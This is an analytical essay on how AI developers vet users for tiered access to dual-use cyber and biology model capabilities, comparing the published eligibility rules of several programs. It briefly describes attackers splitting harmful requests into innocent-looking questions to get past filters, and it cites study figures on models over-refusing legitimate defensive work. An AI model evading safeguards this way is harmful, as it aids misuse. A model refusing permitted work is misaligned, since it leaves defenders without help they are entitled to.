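# Published eligibility criteria for tiered and trusted access to frontier AI models

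## Why some AI capabilities are open only to vetted users

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models built so far. Anyone with an account can use most of them, but in 2026 two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered some models or model abilities only through access programs, which are limited to people and organisations that pass a vetting process. A program may have several tiers, or levels of access, each with its own conditions and permitted uses. The users are mainly people who defend computer systems, along with some life scientists.

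The developer usually decides who gets access, sometimes working with the US government, and its decisions matter commercially. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one restricted model. Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question from whether those organisations could have read the admission rules beforehand and whether the same rules would have applied to all of them.

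### Abilities that serve both defence and attack

A dual-use capability is one that serves defence or research but can also cause harm. A standard example in cybersecurity is checking whether an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Large systems contain many flaws, and a good number don't matter because no attacker could reach them, so defenders need to know which ones to fix first. One reliable way to find out is to write a small program that takes advantage of the flaw, called an exploit, and run it on a test copy of the system. After fixing the flaw, the defender runs the exploit again to confirm that it fails. An attacker could use the same exploit to break into someone else's server.

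OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 responded under different access settings to a request for a working exploit of an already published flaw. With the default settings, the model refused or offered harmless substitutes, such as a tool that checks software versions. With the settings for vetted defenders, it wrote the exploit but was still not allowed to run it against a live machine. That required another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available to a smaller group. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in skill, so in this case vetting reduced refusals more than it gave users a more capable model.

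Some AI capabilities in biology also have both beneficial and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments as abilities that could speed up work on drugs and vaccines but could also help someone recreate a biological threat. An attacker would still need access to laboratories and materials, which is an obstacle but not an absolute one.

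Developers address these risks with safeguards. They train models to refuse risky requests and add automatic filters to block them. The filters are often classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of danger. In 2025, OpenAI described a biology monitor that blocks responses that look unsafe and sends those cases to automated review, with human review where necessary. For dual-use questions, the company trained its models to give the general public high-level explanations without step-by-step laboratory detail. That may well be a sensible default, but it means a working virologist gets the same high-level answer as a novice.

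### Why the text of a request is not enough

Even a more intelligent filter could not judge some requests from their text alone, because whether it is safe to answer them depends on who is asking and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that sees only the text must treat a vaccine researcher and an attacker alike, so it either over-refuses by blocking both or under-refuses by answering both. Attackers can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions, each of which a legitimate scientist might ask.

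Users can say who they are in a chat, but attackers can easily lie. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to statements about authorisation, using 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Removing the statement and asking again lowered the rate on the same tasks to 13.7%, although a second attempt at a refused prompt will sometimes succeed by luck.

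The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the underlying pattern is harder to dismiss. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of authority as a trick because people trying to get around safeguards often make them. If so, the distrust has some basis, but it also disadvantages honest defenders.

Some researchers think developers can decide whether to refuse by looking only at the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each request on five properties, including how much it would contribute to an attack, how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. This could produce much better refusal decisions on average than banning alarming words. But when defenders and attackers make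 the same request, the framework still gives them the same answer.

The alternative is to check who the user is. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out an early version for cybersecurity, in which filters would block dual-use requests from most users, but researchers who had proved their identity could make them under closer monitoring. Wybitul proposed something similar for biology, with an identity check for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. He estimated that a basic identity check would cost under two dollars per user, and that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Both figures are for a system that nobody had built, and they leave out two drawbacks he acknowledged. Tying real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and certificates that exist only in some countries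 would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere.

By April 2026 OpenAI was making the same case about its own product. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access.

### The programs of 2026

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February. In April Anthropic began *Project Glasswing*, which gave named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The same month OpenAI added tiers to its own program and said it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. On 2 June the US president signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced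 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework through which developers and the government would together choose "trusted partners" for early access, but it does not define that term. A week later, according to Axios, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model with protections that blocked some high-risk cyber and biology requests. In October Anthropic replaced the single access level in its scheme for security professionals with three tiers, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program*.

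### What vetting consists of

People often speak of "verification" as if it were the whole of a program. Anthropic's scheme shows that there is more to it.

| Part of a program | Question it answers | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Is the applicant who they claim to be? | Photo identification for a person; a registration number for a business |
| Eligibility criteria | Does this applicant qualify for this tier? | Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier |
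| Terms of use | What may a user do once admitted? | Security work for customers needs a separate approval |
| Monitoring | What is the admitted user in fact doing? | Anthropic generally retains users' data in order to detect misuse |

Identity verification is also called KYC ("know your customer"), a term from banking. An eligibility criterion is any condition that affects whether an applicant is admitted, so passing an identity check is usually one criterion among several. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, listed five kinds of factor that could count against an organisation, only one of which was whether Anthropic could confirm the organisation's identity. In April OpenAI committed to "clear, objective criteria and methods" and gave strong KYC and identity verification as its examples. A passport check is about as objective as a criterion can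 be, but criminals can also hold genuine passports, so the check doesn't settle which people with valid documents should get access.

Terms of use are easy to mistake for eligibility criteria because they often cover the same subject. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets a criterion when it asks applicants for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its terms then limit the conduct of an admitted organisation by confining it to the research described in its approved application. A developer can publish a long, precise list of forbidden uses without telling applicants much about their chances of admission.

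Providers monitor use partly because vetting cannot establish what a person intends. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests models refuse, recommends giving verified scientists access to some sensitive material under institutional oversight, but warns that people may share their credentials and that intent is harder to verify than identity. The need for monitoring can also affect who gets access. OpenAI said that customers who want it to keep no record of their use may face limits on access to its more permissive models, because it would be less able to see what they were doing. An applicant with a legitimate purpose could therefore still be restricted because of how it handles data.

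### Measures for judging admission rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements for a set of commands to count as law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists them: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should follow the rules they have declared. Three of the eight are especially useful for judging admissions.

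Publicity, which Fuller called promulgation, is the degree to which an outsider can learn the criteria before applying. Stability, which he called constancy, is the degree to which criteria stay the same, or change only with notice and for stated reasons. Consistency means treating applicants alike when they are alike under the stated criteria. It corresponds to what Fuller called congruence between official action and declared rule, and differs from his demand that rules not contradict one another, which is sometimes also called consistency. The gatekeeper has discretion, the freedom to decide a case either way, where the stated criteria do not settle it.

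A company can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, it might apply detailed internal rules consistently but never publish them. Applicants would be treated equally, but they could not plan for the rules, and nobody outside the company could confirm that the treatment was equal.

One may object that a company is not a state and owes nobody a legal code for choosing its customers. The objection has some force. Fuller himself thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that general rules did not suit every task of governing and that some called for managerial direction instead. A developer that picks five firms to try out an unfinished product is managing. The comparison with law fits better as a program grows to thousands of users and as exclusion starts to lose firms business or leave systems undefended.

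Publishing the rules also helps attackers, who can learn from them what to fake. How much it helps depends on the rule. If a program requires a professional certificate that the issuer will confirm, an attacker who knows this still has to obtain the certificate. But a warning sign that reviewers look for in applications loses most of its value once everyone knows about it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for detection methods than for the basic conditions of entry.

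A rule can meet Fuller's requirements, which concern the form of rules, and still be a bad rule. Suppose a developer announces a year ahead that only companies with more than 10,000 employees may use its model for finding software flaws, and then never changes the rule or makes an exception. The rule is public, stable and consistent, but it admits a large restaurant chain and excludes three volunteers who maintain encryption software that half the internet relies on. Headcount is a poor guide to whether applicants will misuse the model or how much good they could do with it. The rule lacks relevance, which is the degree to which a criterion tracks the risk of misuse or the defensive benefit of access.

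Legal philosophers have long argued that rules can be well drafted and evenly applied yet still be deeply unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites apartheid law in South Africa, a far graver case than access to AI models, as a common example. Fuller thought that well-made law was still somewhat more likely to be just in practice, because even very bad regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. This link is tentative and other philosophers dispute it, but a modest version seems plausible for access programs. A developer that wanted to favour its best customers would probably find it easier to do so quietly than to announce it.

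### Safety and control as rival explanations

A program serves safety to the extent that the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders or researchers best explain its admissions, and control to the extent that advantage to the gatekeeper or its allies explains them better. Both definitions depend on who gets in and who does not, rather than on executives' motives, so a developer sincerely worried about misuse could still run a program whose admissions follow its sales.

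The stated reasons for restricting access all concern safety. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or malicious actors. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In its June report, Axios observed that selective access also gave both companies a way to sell dangerous hacking abilities while keeping them with defenders, at a time when both were considering a stock-market listing.

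A program may serve both defensive and commercial aims, and often a single admission will serve both. A company that runs a large share of the world's cloud servers is an obvious choice on defensive grounds, and any developer would also want it as a customer. Its admission is weak evidence for either explanation because it would be expected under both. Decisions about applicants who score highly on only one count are better evidence. Examples are the unpaid maintainer of widely used code who will never be a large customer, and the big spender with little to defend.

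## Publicity: what cyber defenders can learn before they apply

Applying to an access program can be a lot of work for a security firm, which may have to buy hardware keys, run background checks on its staff and find an old client report it can show with the names blacked out. The reward can also be large. Axios observed in June that competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. The more the developer has published about who gets in, the better a firm can judge beforehand whether applying is worth the work.

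### Grades of publicity

Applicants learn the least about eligibility when a developer publishes only a list of members. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announces the first organisations in the company's program, from open-source security teams to very large enterprises. A firm outside the program can look for members that resemble it, but it can't tell whether they got in because of their skill, their size or an existing contract.

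A stated purpose is somewhat more useful. In July 2026, Anthropic invited people to apply to its Cyber Verification Program if they had a "legitimate defensive purpose" and its safeguards were interfering with their work. A company with no security researchers can infer from this that the program is probably not for it. But nearly every serious applicant, honest or not, will claim a defensive purpose.

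Some developers go further and publish the factors they consider, such as an applicant's identity or intended use. Applicants then know what reviewers will look at, but not how much each factor counts or what would be good enough. Naming the evidence for each type of applicant is more informative, because a firm can check the list against the documents it has. Conditions that guarantee admission would be the most informative, such as a promise to admit every firm that holds a certain accreditation and passes an identity check.

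What applicants can learn also depends on the kind of condition a developer publishes. Applicants must meet a necessary condition to get access, such as OpenAI's minimum age of 18 for individuals. Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees access, whatever else is true of the applicant. Other evidence makes approval likelier or quicker but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Necessary conditions save applicants and developers time by letting people who don't meet them rule themselves out, but even a long list of them can still leave a well-qualified applicant unsure of being approved.

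### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes more detailed admission rules for cyber defenders than OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. As of early December 2026, the lowest of its three tiers covers most defensive work. The middle tier adds penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and red teaming, in which they imitate a real attacker. The highest tier is for tests on systems whose failure could endanger the public.

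| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is exploitable | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight operating systems or transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit for organisations; one person for an individual approval | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
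| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, new API keys every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

API keys are the passwords that a customer's software uses to connect to the model, so a stolen key could give a stranger the customer's access. Organisations attest to their own security controls, so Anthropic relies partly on their word, though its software enforces some of the rules on keys. The sign-in and key rules for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December.

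To apply for Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest to the controls. Anthropic doesn't ask for certificates or a track record at this level, so an independent researcher can learn almost everything about how to apply. Only the description of the work is open-ended, and Anthropic doesn't publish what would make a description inadequate.

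The rules for Red Team Access are much more specific and depend on the type of applicant. A company's in-house red team has the most to prepare. It needs proof that the company has a serious security program. This can be the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II audit report, or a bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, and they must also be listed in their sector's registry. The team must give its name, leader and approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its members are qualified, through offensive security certificates, public research or talks, or a redacted report of an internal test. A government red team must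 meet the same requirements, except for the proof of a security program and the registry listing.

An established testing firm has a much shorter list. It needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws, will also do, as will the authority to assign CVE numbers. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

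- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- evidence of client work within the past year, in the form of a redacted test report, statement of work or reference

Most of these items are clear-cut. Anyone can work out whether a business registration is a year old, and reviewers can check a certificate with its issuer. Anthropic also explains that links to public registries and certification directories speed up a review, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This advice concerns evidence that only helps an application.

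The main list is less clear about what is required. Anthropic warns that matching a row of its table "doesn't guarantee approval", so the listed evidence is not sufficient. It is probably necessary, since Anthropic tells smaller firms to have "all of the following" ready, but Anthropic never says that it will reject an application with an item missing. A firm that is 11 months old can't tell whether an excellent client reference might make up for the missing month. Some applicants may also struggle to find their row. For example, a university group that writes exploits for research is not a testing firm, and it is not clearly an in-house red team.

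A bigger gap concerns what could count against an applicant. In October, Anthropic published a list of such factors that went well beyond identity. They included a main business outside defence, a legal environment that might allow someone to compel access, and a risk of the capabilities being diverted. Anthropic also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The December text doesn't include this list, so applicants can't tell whether Anthropic has stopped considering these factors or still considers them without saying so. A testing firm with mostly army contracts could have learned in October that those contracts might hurt its chances. In the December text, it would find a detailed account of how to prove its competence as a tester, but no sign that its customers might be a problem.

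Specialized Access is the least predictable of the three tiers. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. It states that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, but it does not list acceptable documents as it does for Red Team Access. Publishing less detail about the highest tier may be reasonable if applicants are few and their circumstances differ widely, but a refusal at this tier might also leave the most important systems untested.

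An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one receives the lower tier while the review continues, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. An applicant that misjudges its eligibility therefore loses less time than it would in a program with one application round a year. But Anthropic does not promise to explain refusals, so an applicant may not know what to fix before reapplying.

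### OpenAI's promise of objective criteria

In April 2026, OpenAI promised to use clear and objective criteria to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". It said that it would automate the process over time and that it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This was a higher standard than most companies set themselves when they choose customers, so OpenAI's published rules are worth reading closely.

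By December the rules covered two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, which the company had introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and is meant for penetration testing, exploit development and similar work. The difference is large for offensive tasks. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. A professional penetration tester who gets Blue instead of Red may therefore gain very little for this part of the job.

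OpenAI's rules for individuals, who can apply only for Blue, are precise. An applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with stronger ways to sign in, and register at least one physical FIDO2 security key. OpenAI does not accept two models of key, the TrustKey T110 and T120. The rules are less precise about geography, since OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region but doesn't name the regions.

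These are the kind of objective criteria that OpenAI promised, but nearly all of them concern the security of the account and the identity of its owner. Someone with a passport, the right security key and no security experience can meet them as easily as someone who has spent ten years finding software flaws. OpenAI states that completing the steps does not guarantee approval, so the criteria are necessary but not sufficient, and the rest of the decision would have to distinguish between these two applicants. OpenAI also notes that some individuals may have access to the higher tier, Red, "as an exception". Nobody can apply for this route, and OpenAI doesn't explain how those individuals got access.

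Organisations get less precise rules. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gave four factors that affect what access the company approves, and the current help page for Daybreak repeats them:

- identity and trust verification
- risk considerations
- the intended use case
- the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem

OpenAI introduces its criteria with "such as", so there may be others. Identity is the easiest to turn into a clear test. Intended use is also fairly predictable, because OpenAI lists the kinds of work that belong to each tier. "Risk considerations" could refer to the applicant's own security, its country, its customers or something else. It is even harder for applicants to judge their own ability to strengthen the ecosystem. That criterion might favour a large vendor whose product protects millions of computers, or one person who maintains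 neglected software that those computers depend on. OpenAI has published no measure for deciding between them.

Applicants can learn little more from the application form. The only "Requirements to join" in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* are to complete the form accurately and to be willing to answer further questions, which any honest applicant can do. The questions offer some clues. An August version of the form had sections on the organisation, its contact person, its relationship to OpenAI and how it planned to benefit from the program. An applicant could see that OpenAI was interested in the relationship, but not whether a long one would help.

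After an organisation submits the form, the identity-verification company Persona contacts it to verify the business. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the organisation whether it may have Blue, Red or both. OpenAI doesn't publish what these checks consist of. Organisations with Red access need another approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI publishes the technical setup for that model, including the default of accepting requests only from listed internet addresses, but not its criteria for choosing among Red organisations.

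OpenAI publishes one clear sufficient condition for access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is that every organisation with Red access is eligible. Anthropic had a similar rule in October, when it moved existing Project Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. Both rules help organisations that the company has already admitted, but outsiders still have to pass its initial judgement.

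Rejected applicants may not learn much afterwards either. If an account remains ineligible after verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result". This protects the company's fraud detection methods but leaves honest applicants without an explanation.

OpenAI could reply that it promised objective criteria, not public ones, and that its reviewers may well follow a precise internal rulebook. The program has also become more open. In February OpenAI described access to its more permissive models as "invite-only", but now any business can find the form and ask for Red.

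### A small testing firm applies to both

Suppose a penetration-testing firm registered as a business 14 months ago. It has two testers with recognised offensive-security certificates and one redacted report from a client job, but no accreditation or CVE credit. It wants a model that will write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Red from OpenAI.

| What the firm has | Anthropic's Red Team Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
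|---|---|---|
| A business registration 14 months old | Meets the one-year minimum | No published minimum |
| Two certified testers | Exactly meets the minimum | No published minimum; OpenAI may ask about the firm's capabilities |
| One redacted report | Counts if it dates from the last 12 months | No published role |

The firm can check its application against Anthropic's rules before sending it. A report on the firm's first job could be 13 months old, which is too old, but a more recent statement of work or client reference would do instead. The firm also needs public information about its services, and its own website is acceptable. The security controls include company-controlled devices and background checks, and could be harder to meet for two people who have so far worked on their personal laptops.

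The firm can also plan ahead. If one tester left, it would no longer match the row for smaller firms, so it might pay for a third person to take an exam. It could also look for a flaw in a widely used product and report it responsibly. A recent CVE credit in the firm's name would move it into the row for established firms, where one proof is enough. A founder who read the rules on the day the firm registered would have known to expect about a year's wait.

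The firm cannot work out from any of this how likely it is to get in. If its documents are sound, it can reasonably expect that Anthropic won't turn it down for lack of the listed evidence, but Anthropic could still refuse it for another reason, such as those it published in October. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it will have that while it waits.

With OpenAI, the firm can predict the steps but not much about the result. It must fill in the form, pass the business check and use single sign-on for Red, but it does not know whether 14 months counts as young, whether two testers are enough or whether anyone will want to see its report. OpenAI recommends that most teams start with Blue, which might be easier to get but would probably not help much with advanced exploits. OpenAI could be the more generous of the two companies in practice, since publishing fewer conditions doesn't mean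 admitting fewer people. The firm may well have a good chance, but it can't find out without applying.

Both programs cover only internal work by default, which is a further complication for any business that tests other people's systems. Anthropic has a separate application for security services to clients, open to organisations it has already approved. OpenAI lets users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which seems to include penetration testing. But its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", and its help page directs people with outward-facing work to a separate partner program. A penetration-testing firm therefore can't be sure from the published text that Daybreak Red covers its ordinary business.

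### Google, Microsoft and the others

Google tells applicants even less about its rules. In July it restricted a cyber model to governments and trusted partners, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that the company had not published its selection criteria. In September Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations a newer model and CodeMender, a tool for finding and repairing flaws in code. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) said the program had more than 650 partners and would give priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology platforms.

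On its *Fairwind Program* page, Google DeepMind promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria". The page does not list the criteria, and a web search turned up no list elsewhere. Google discloses that it runs background checks on an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". It also publishes security terms for members, including phishing-resistant sign-in. Google has therefore given a purpose, three priority groups and a couple of factors. The small testing firm belongs to none of the three groups, although Google also mentions cybersecurity partners. The firm would have to ask a Google Cloud account team whether it had any chance of admission.

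Microsoft has published even less about its own cyber model. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that works only inside MDASH, the company's system for scanning code for flaws. Microsoft restricts the model to "select" MDASH customers, subject to review and approval. On its product page, Microsoft calls these customers "verified defenders" and tells readers to sign up for MDASH, but doesn't explain how it verifies anyone. A search for eligibility rules found none. A single search covering xAI, Meta, Mistral and Amazon also found no comparable program page, though this is weak evidence that none exists.

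Microsoft's silence is a little surprising, because it already runs a vetted program with public rules. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the fixes come out, so they can prepare protections for their customers. Attackers would like to have the same details, but Microsoft still publishes the conditions for joining. Members must sign a confidentiality agreement, sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and build those protections themselves. They must not make tools for attacking networks, and they must disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Microsoft limits companies in countries with mandatory disclosure rules to the lowest tier, where they get general information six hours before a release.

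The comparison has limits. Details of a flaw lose much of their value once customers install the fix, whereas a model that can find new flaws stays useful to an attacker for much longer. Microsoft also keeps some discretion, since its highest tier is open only by invitation and companies that meet the conditions must still apply. But the program shows that a company can publish its basic conditions of entry, including some that many applicants will fail, while guarding sensitive security information. The small testing firm could quickly see from the list that it doesn't qualify, because it tests systems rather than building protections for them.

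## Discretion: choosing partners by judgement

Anthropic chose the first partners for Project Glasswing by its own judgement, without an open application round or a published test. When it announced the program on 7 April 2026, many of the partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks, so other organisations learned of the program only after Anthropic had filled the first places.

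### How Anthropic built the group

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip designers (NVIDIA and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said their systems represent "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could try to get in. The reason for including Microsoft or the Linux Foundation is clear without written criteria. JPMorganChase is a less obvious choice. It is the largest American bank, but Anthropic didn't explain why it named this bank and no other.

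More than 40 other organisations got access at the same time. Anthropic didn't name them and said only that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. A few names came out later. In its May update, Anthropic gave results from Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, and *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) listed Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, among the early testers. A small specialist firm reading the public list in April would have seen almost nothing but very large organisations, and might have wrongly concluded that firms like itself had no chance of access.

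Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, did have a public route. They could ask for access through an existing program called Claude for Open Source. Anthropic didn't explain in the launch announcement how it would choose among them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* described them as invited. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic didn't disclose whether existing partners could propose new members or object to them, which would matter to a firm whose main competitor was already a partner. Later that month the US government cleared more than 100 "trusted" American organisations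 to use a newer Mythos model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

### Could an outsider have applied the June test?

Anthropic was most specific about its reason for choosing the June group. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of these partners "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

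This is a sensible reason for giving someone a scarce defensive tool, but no outsider could have applied it in advance, because Anthropic published it on the day it announced the group. An organisation that read it on 3 June and hoped to join the next expansion would also have struggled to use it, mainly because it depends so heavily on the word "affect".

A company's software might run in 400 hospitals, each serving an area with 300,000 people and admitting 20,000 patients a year. If everyone who might need one of the hospitals counts as affected by an attack, the total is 120 million people and the company passes. If only the patients admitted in a year count, the total is 8 million. A week-long outage would disrupt the care of roughly 150,000 admitted patients. All three are reasonable ways to count, and the largest answer is about 800 times the smallest.

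Even an agreed way of counting wouldn't settle who gets access. Anthropic gave the figure for "most" partners, so some presumably fell below it. It also never promised a place to everyone above it, and there must be far more than 200 organisations whose software reaches 100 million people. The figure favours reach over size, which helps some small teams. Anthropic's May update described a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. A library like that would easily pass under any method of counting, however few people maintain it.

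Some reported members are hard to explain by the number of people who depend on their code. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates. An attack on its systems could be serious, but its role among European governments probably better explains its inclusion.

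Anthropic was also trying to fill gaps. It noted that the new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had not covered well. This goal is hard to turn into a simple test, because whether an applicant should get in depends on who else is in, and applicants cannot work that out from facts about themselves. If a program already has four cloud providers and no water company, the first water company probably adds more protection than a fifth cloud provider would, even if the cloud provider has more users. Anthropic could still have announced which sectors it wanted next, and it did something close to this in June, when it wrote that future expansions would give priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

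### The unpublished security requirements

Each of the 150 organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic published almost nothing else about these requirements. Its announcements in April, May and June don't specify whether the requirements covered background checks, separate computers, limits on staff numbers or anything else, or who checked that members met them. Invited organisations presumably received the details in private.

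The gap matters because a member with weak security could lose the model's findings, or access to the model itself, to an attacker. Justin Beals, who runs the compliance software company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that organisations with access become "high-value targets" and that "opacity is not a security strategy". Beals has a business interest in more compliance checks, but his point about targets is sound. The writer Om Malik, quoted in Reece (2026), criticised the project's name. Anthropic had chosen the glasswing butterfly partly as an image of transparency, but Malik thought the project itself was opaque and that "the name performs openness".

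Six months after the launch, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its tiered program and published security controls for every tier. These controls may differ from those Glasswing members had to meet in June, but their publication makes it hard to argue that such a list is too dangerous to make public.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars would call Anthropic's June test a standard, and its later demand that a small testing firm have at least two certified testers a rule. Similarly, a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, while a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody has to judge a particular case. He treated the level of detail as a separate question, so a rule can be short or run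 to forty pages.

"At least two certified testers" is a rule, because a firm can count its testers before applying, whereas "could be catastrophic" is a standard whose meaning Anthropic decides each time it considers an organisation.

Kaplow mainly compares the effort that rules and standards require. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the subject and settle the answers in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to guess what they mean and each decision-maker has to work it out again. The choice therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. For eleven launch partners, a written rule would have been a waste of effort. But in June Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. If 200,000 of them applied and each decision took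 four hours, the decisions would take 800,000 hours, or 400 people working for a year. At that scale, even a rule that took a lot of work to write would be worth the effort.

Rules also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should cover, which lawyers call over- and under-inclusiveness. A rule that set the threshold at 100 million users would admit the maker of a popular mobile game but exclude a water company with three million customers, even though an attack on the water company could kill people. A reviewer applying the standard "could be catastrophic" would easily judge both cases correctly.

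A standard can slowly turn into something like a rule if the decision-maker explains its decisions. If Anthropic had published a sentence explaining why it chose each of the first 50 members, a hospital-software company could have found the member most like itself and used that explanation to judge whether it might qualify. A list of names without reasons is much less useful for this, and an unnamed group of 40 gives the company nothing to compare itself with.

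### Interpreting a criterion and overriding it

People who object to discretion often have two different things in mind. One is discretion to interpret a vague criterion. Two reviewers might disagree about whether an attack on the hospital company would be catastrophic, but they are trying to answer the same question, and evidence about the hospitals could change their minds. The other is discretion to ignore a criterion, by refusing an applicant who meets it or admitting one who doesn't, in which case evidence about the hospitals might make no difference.

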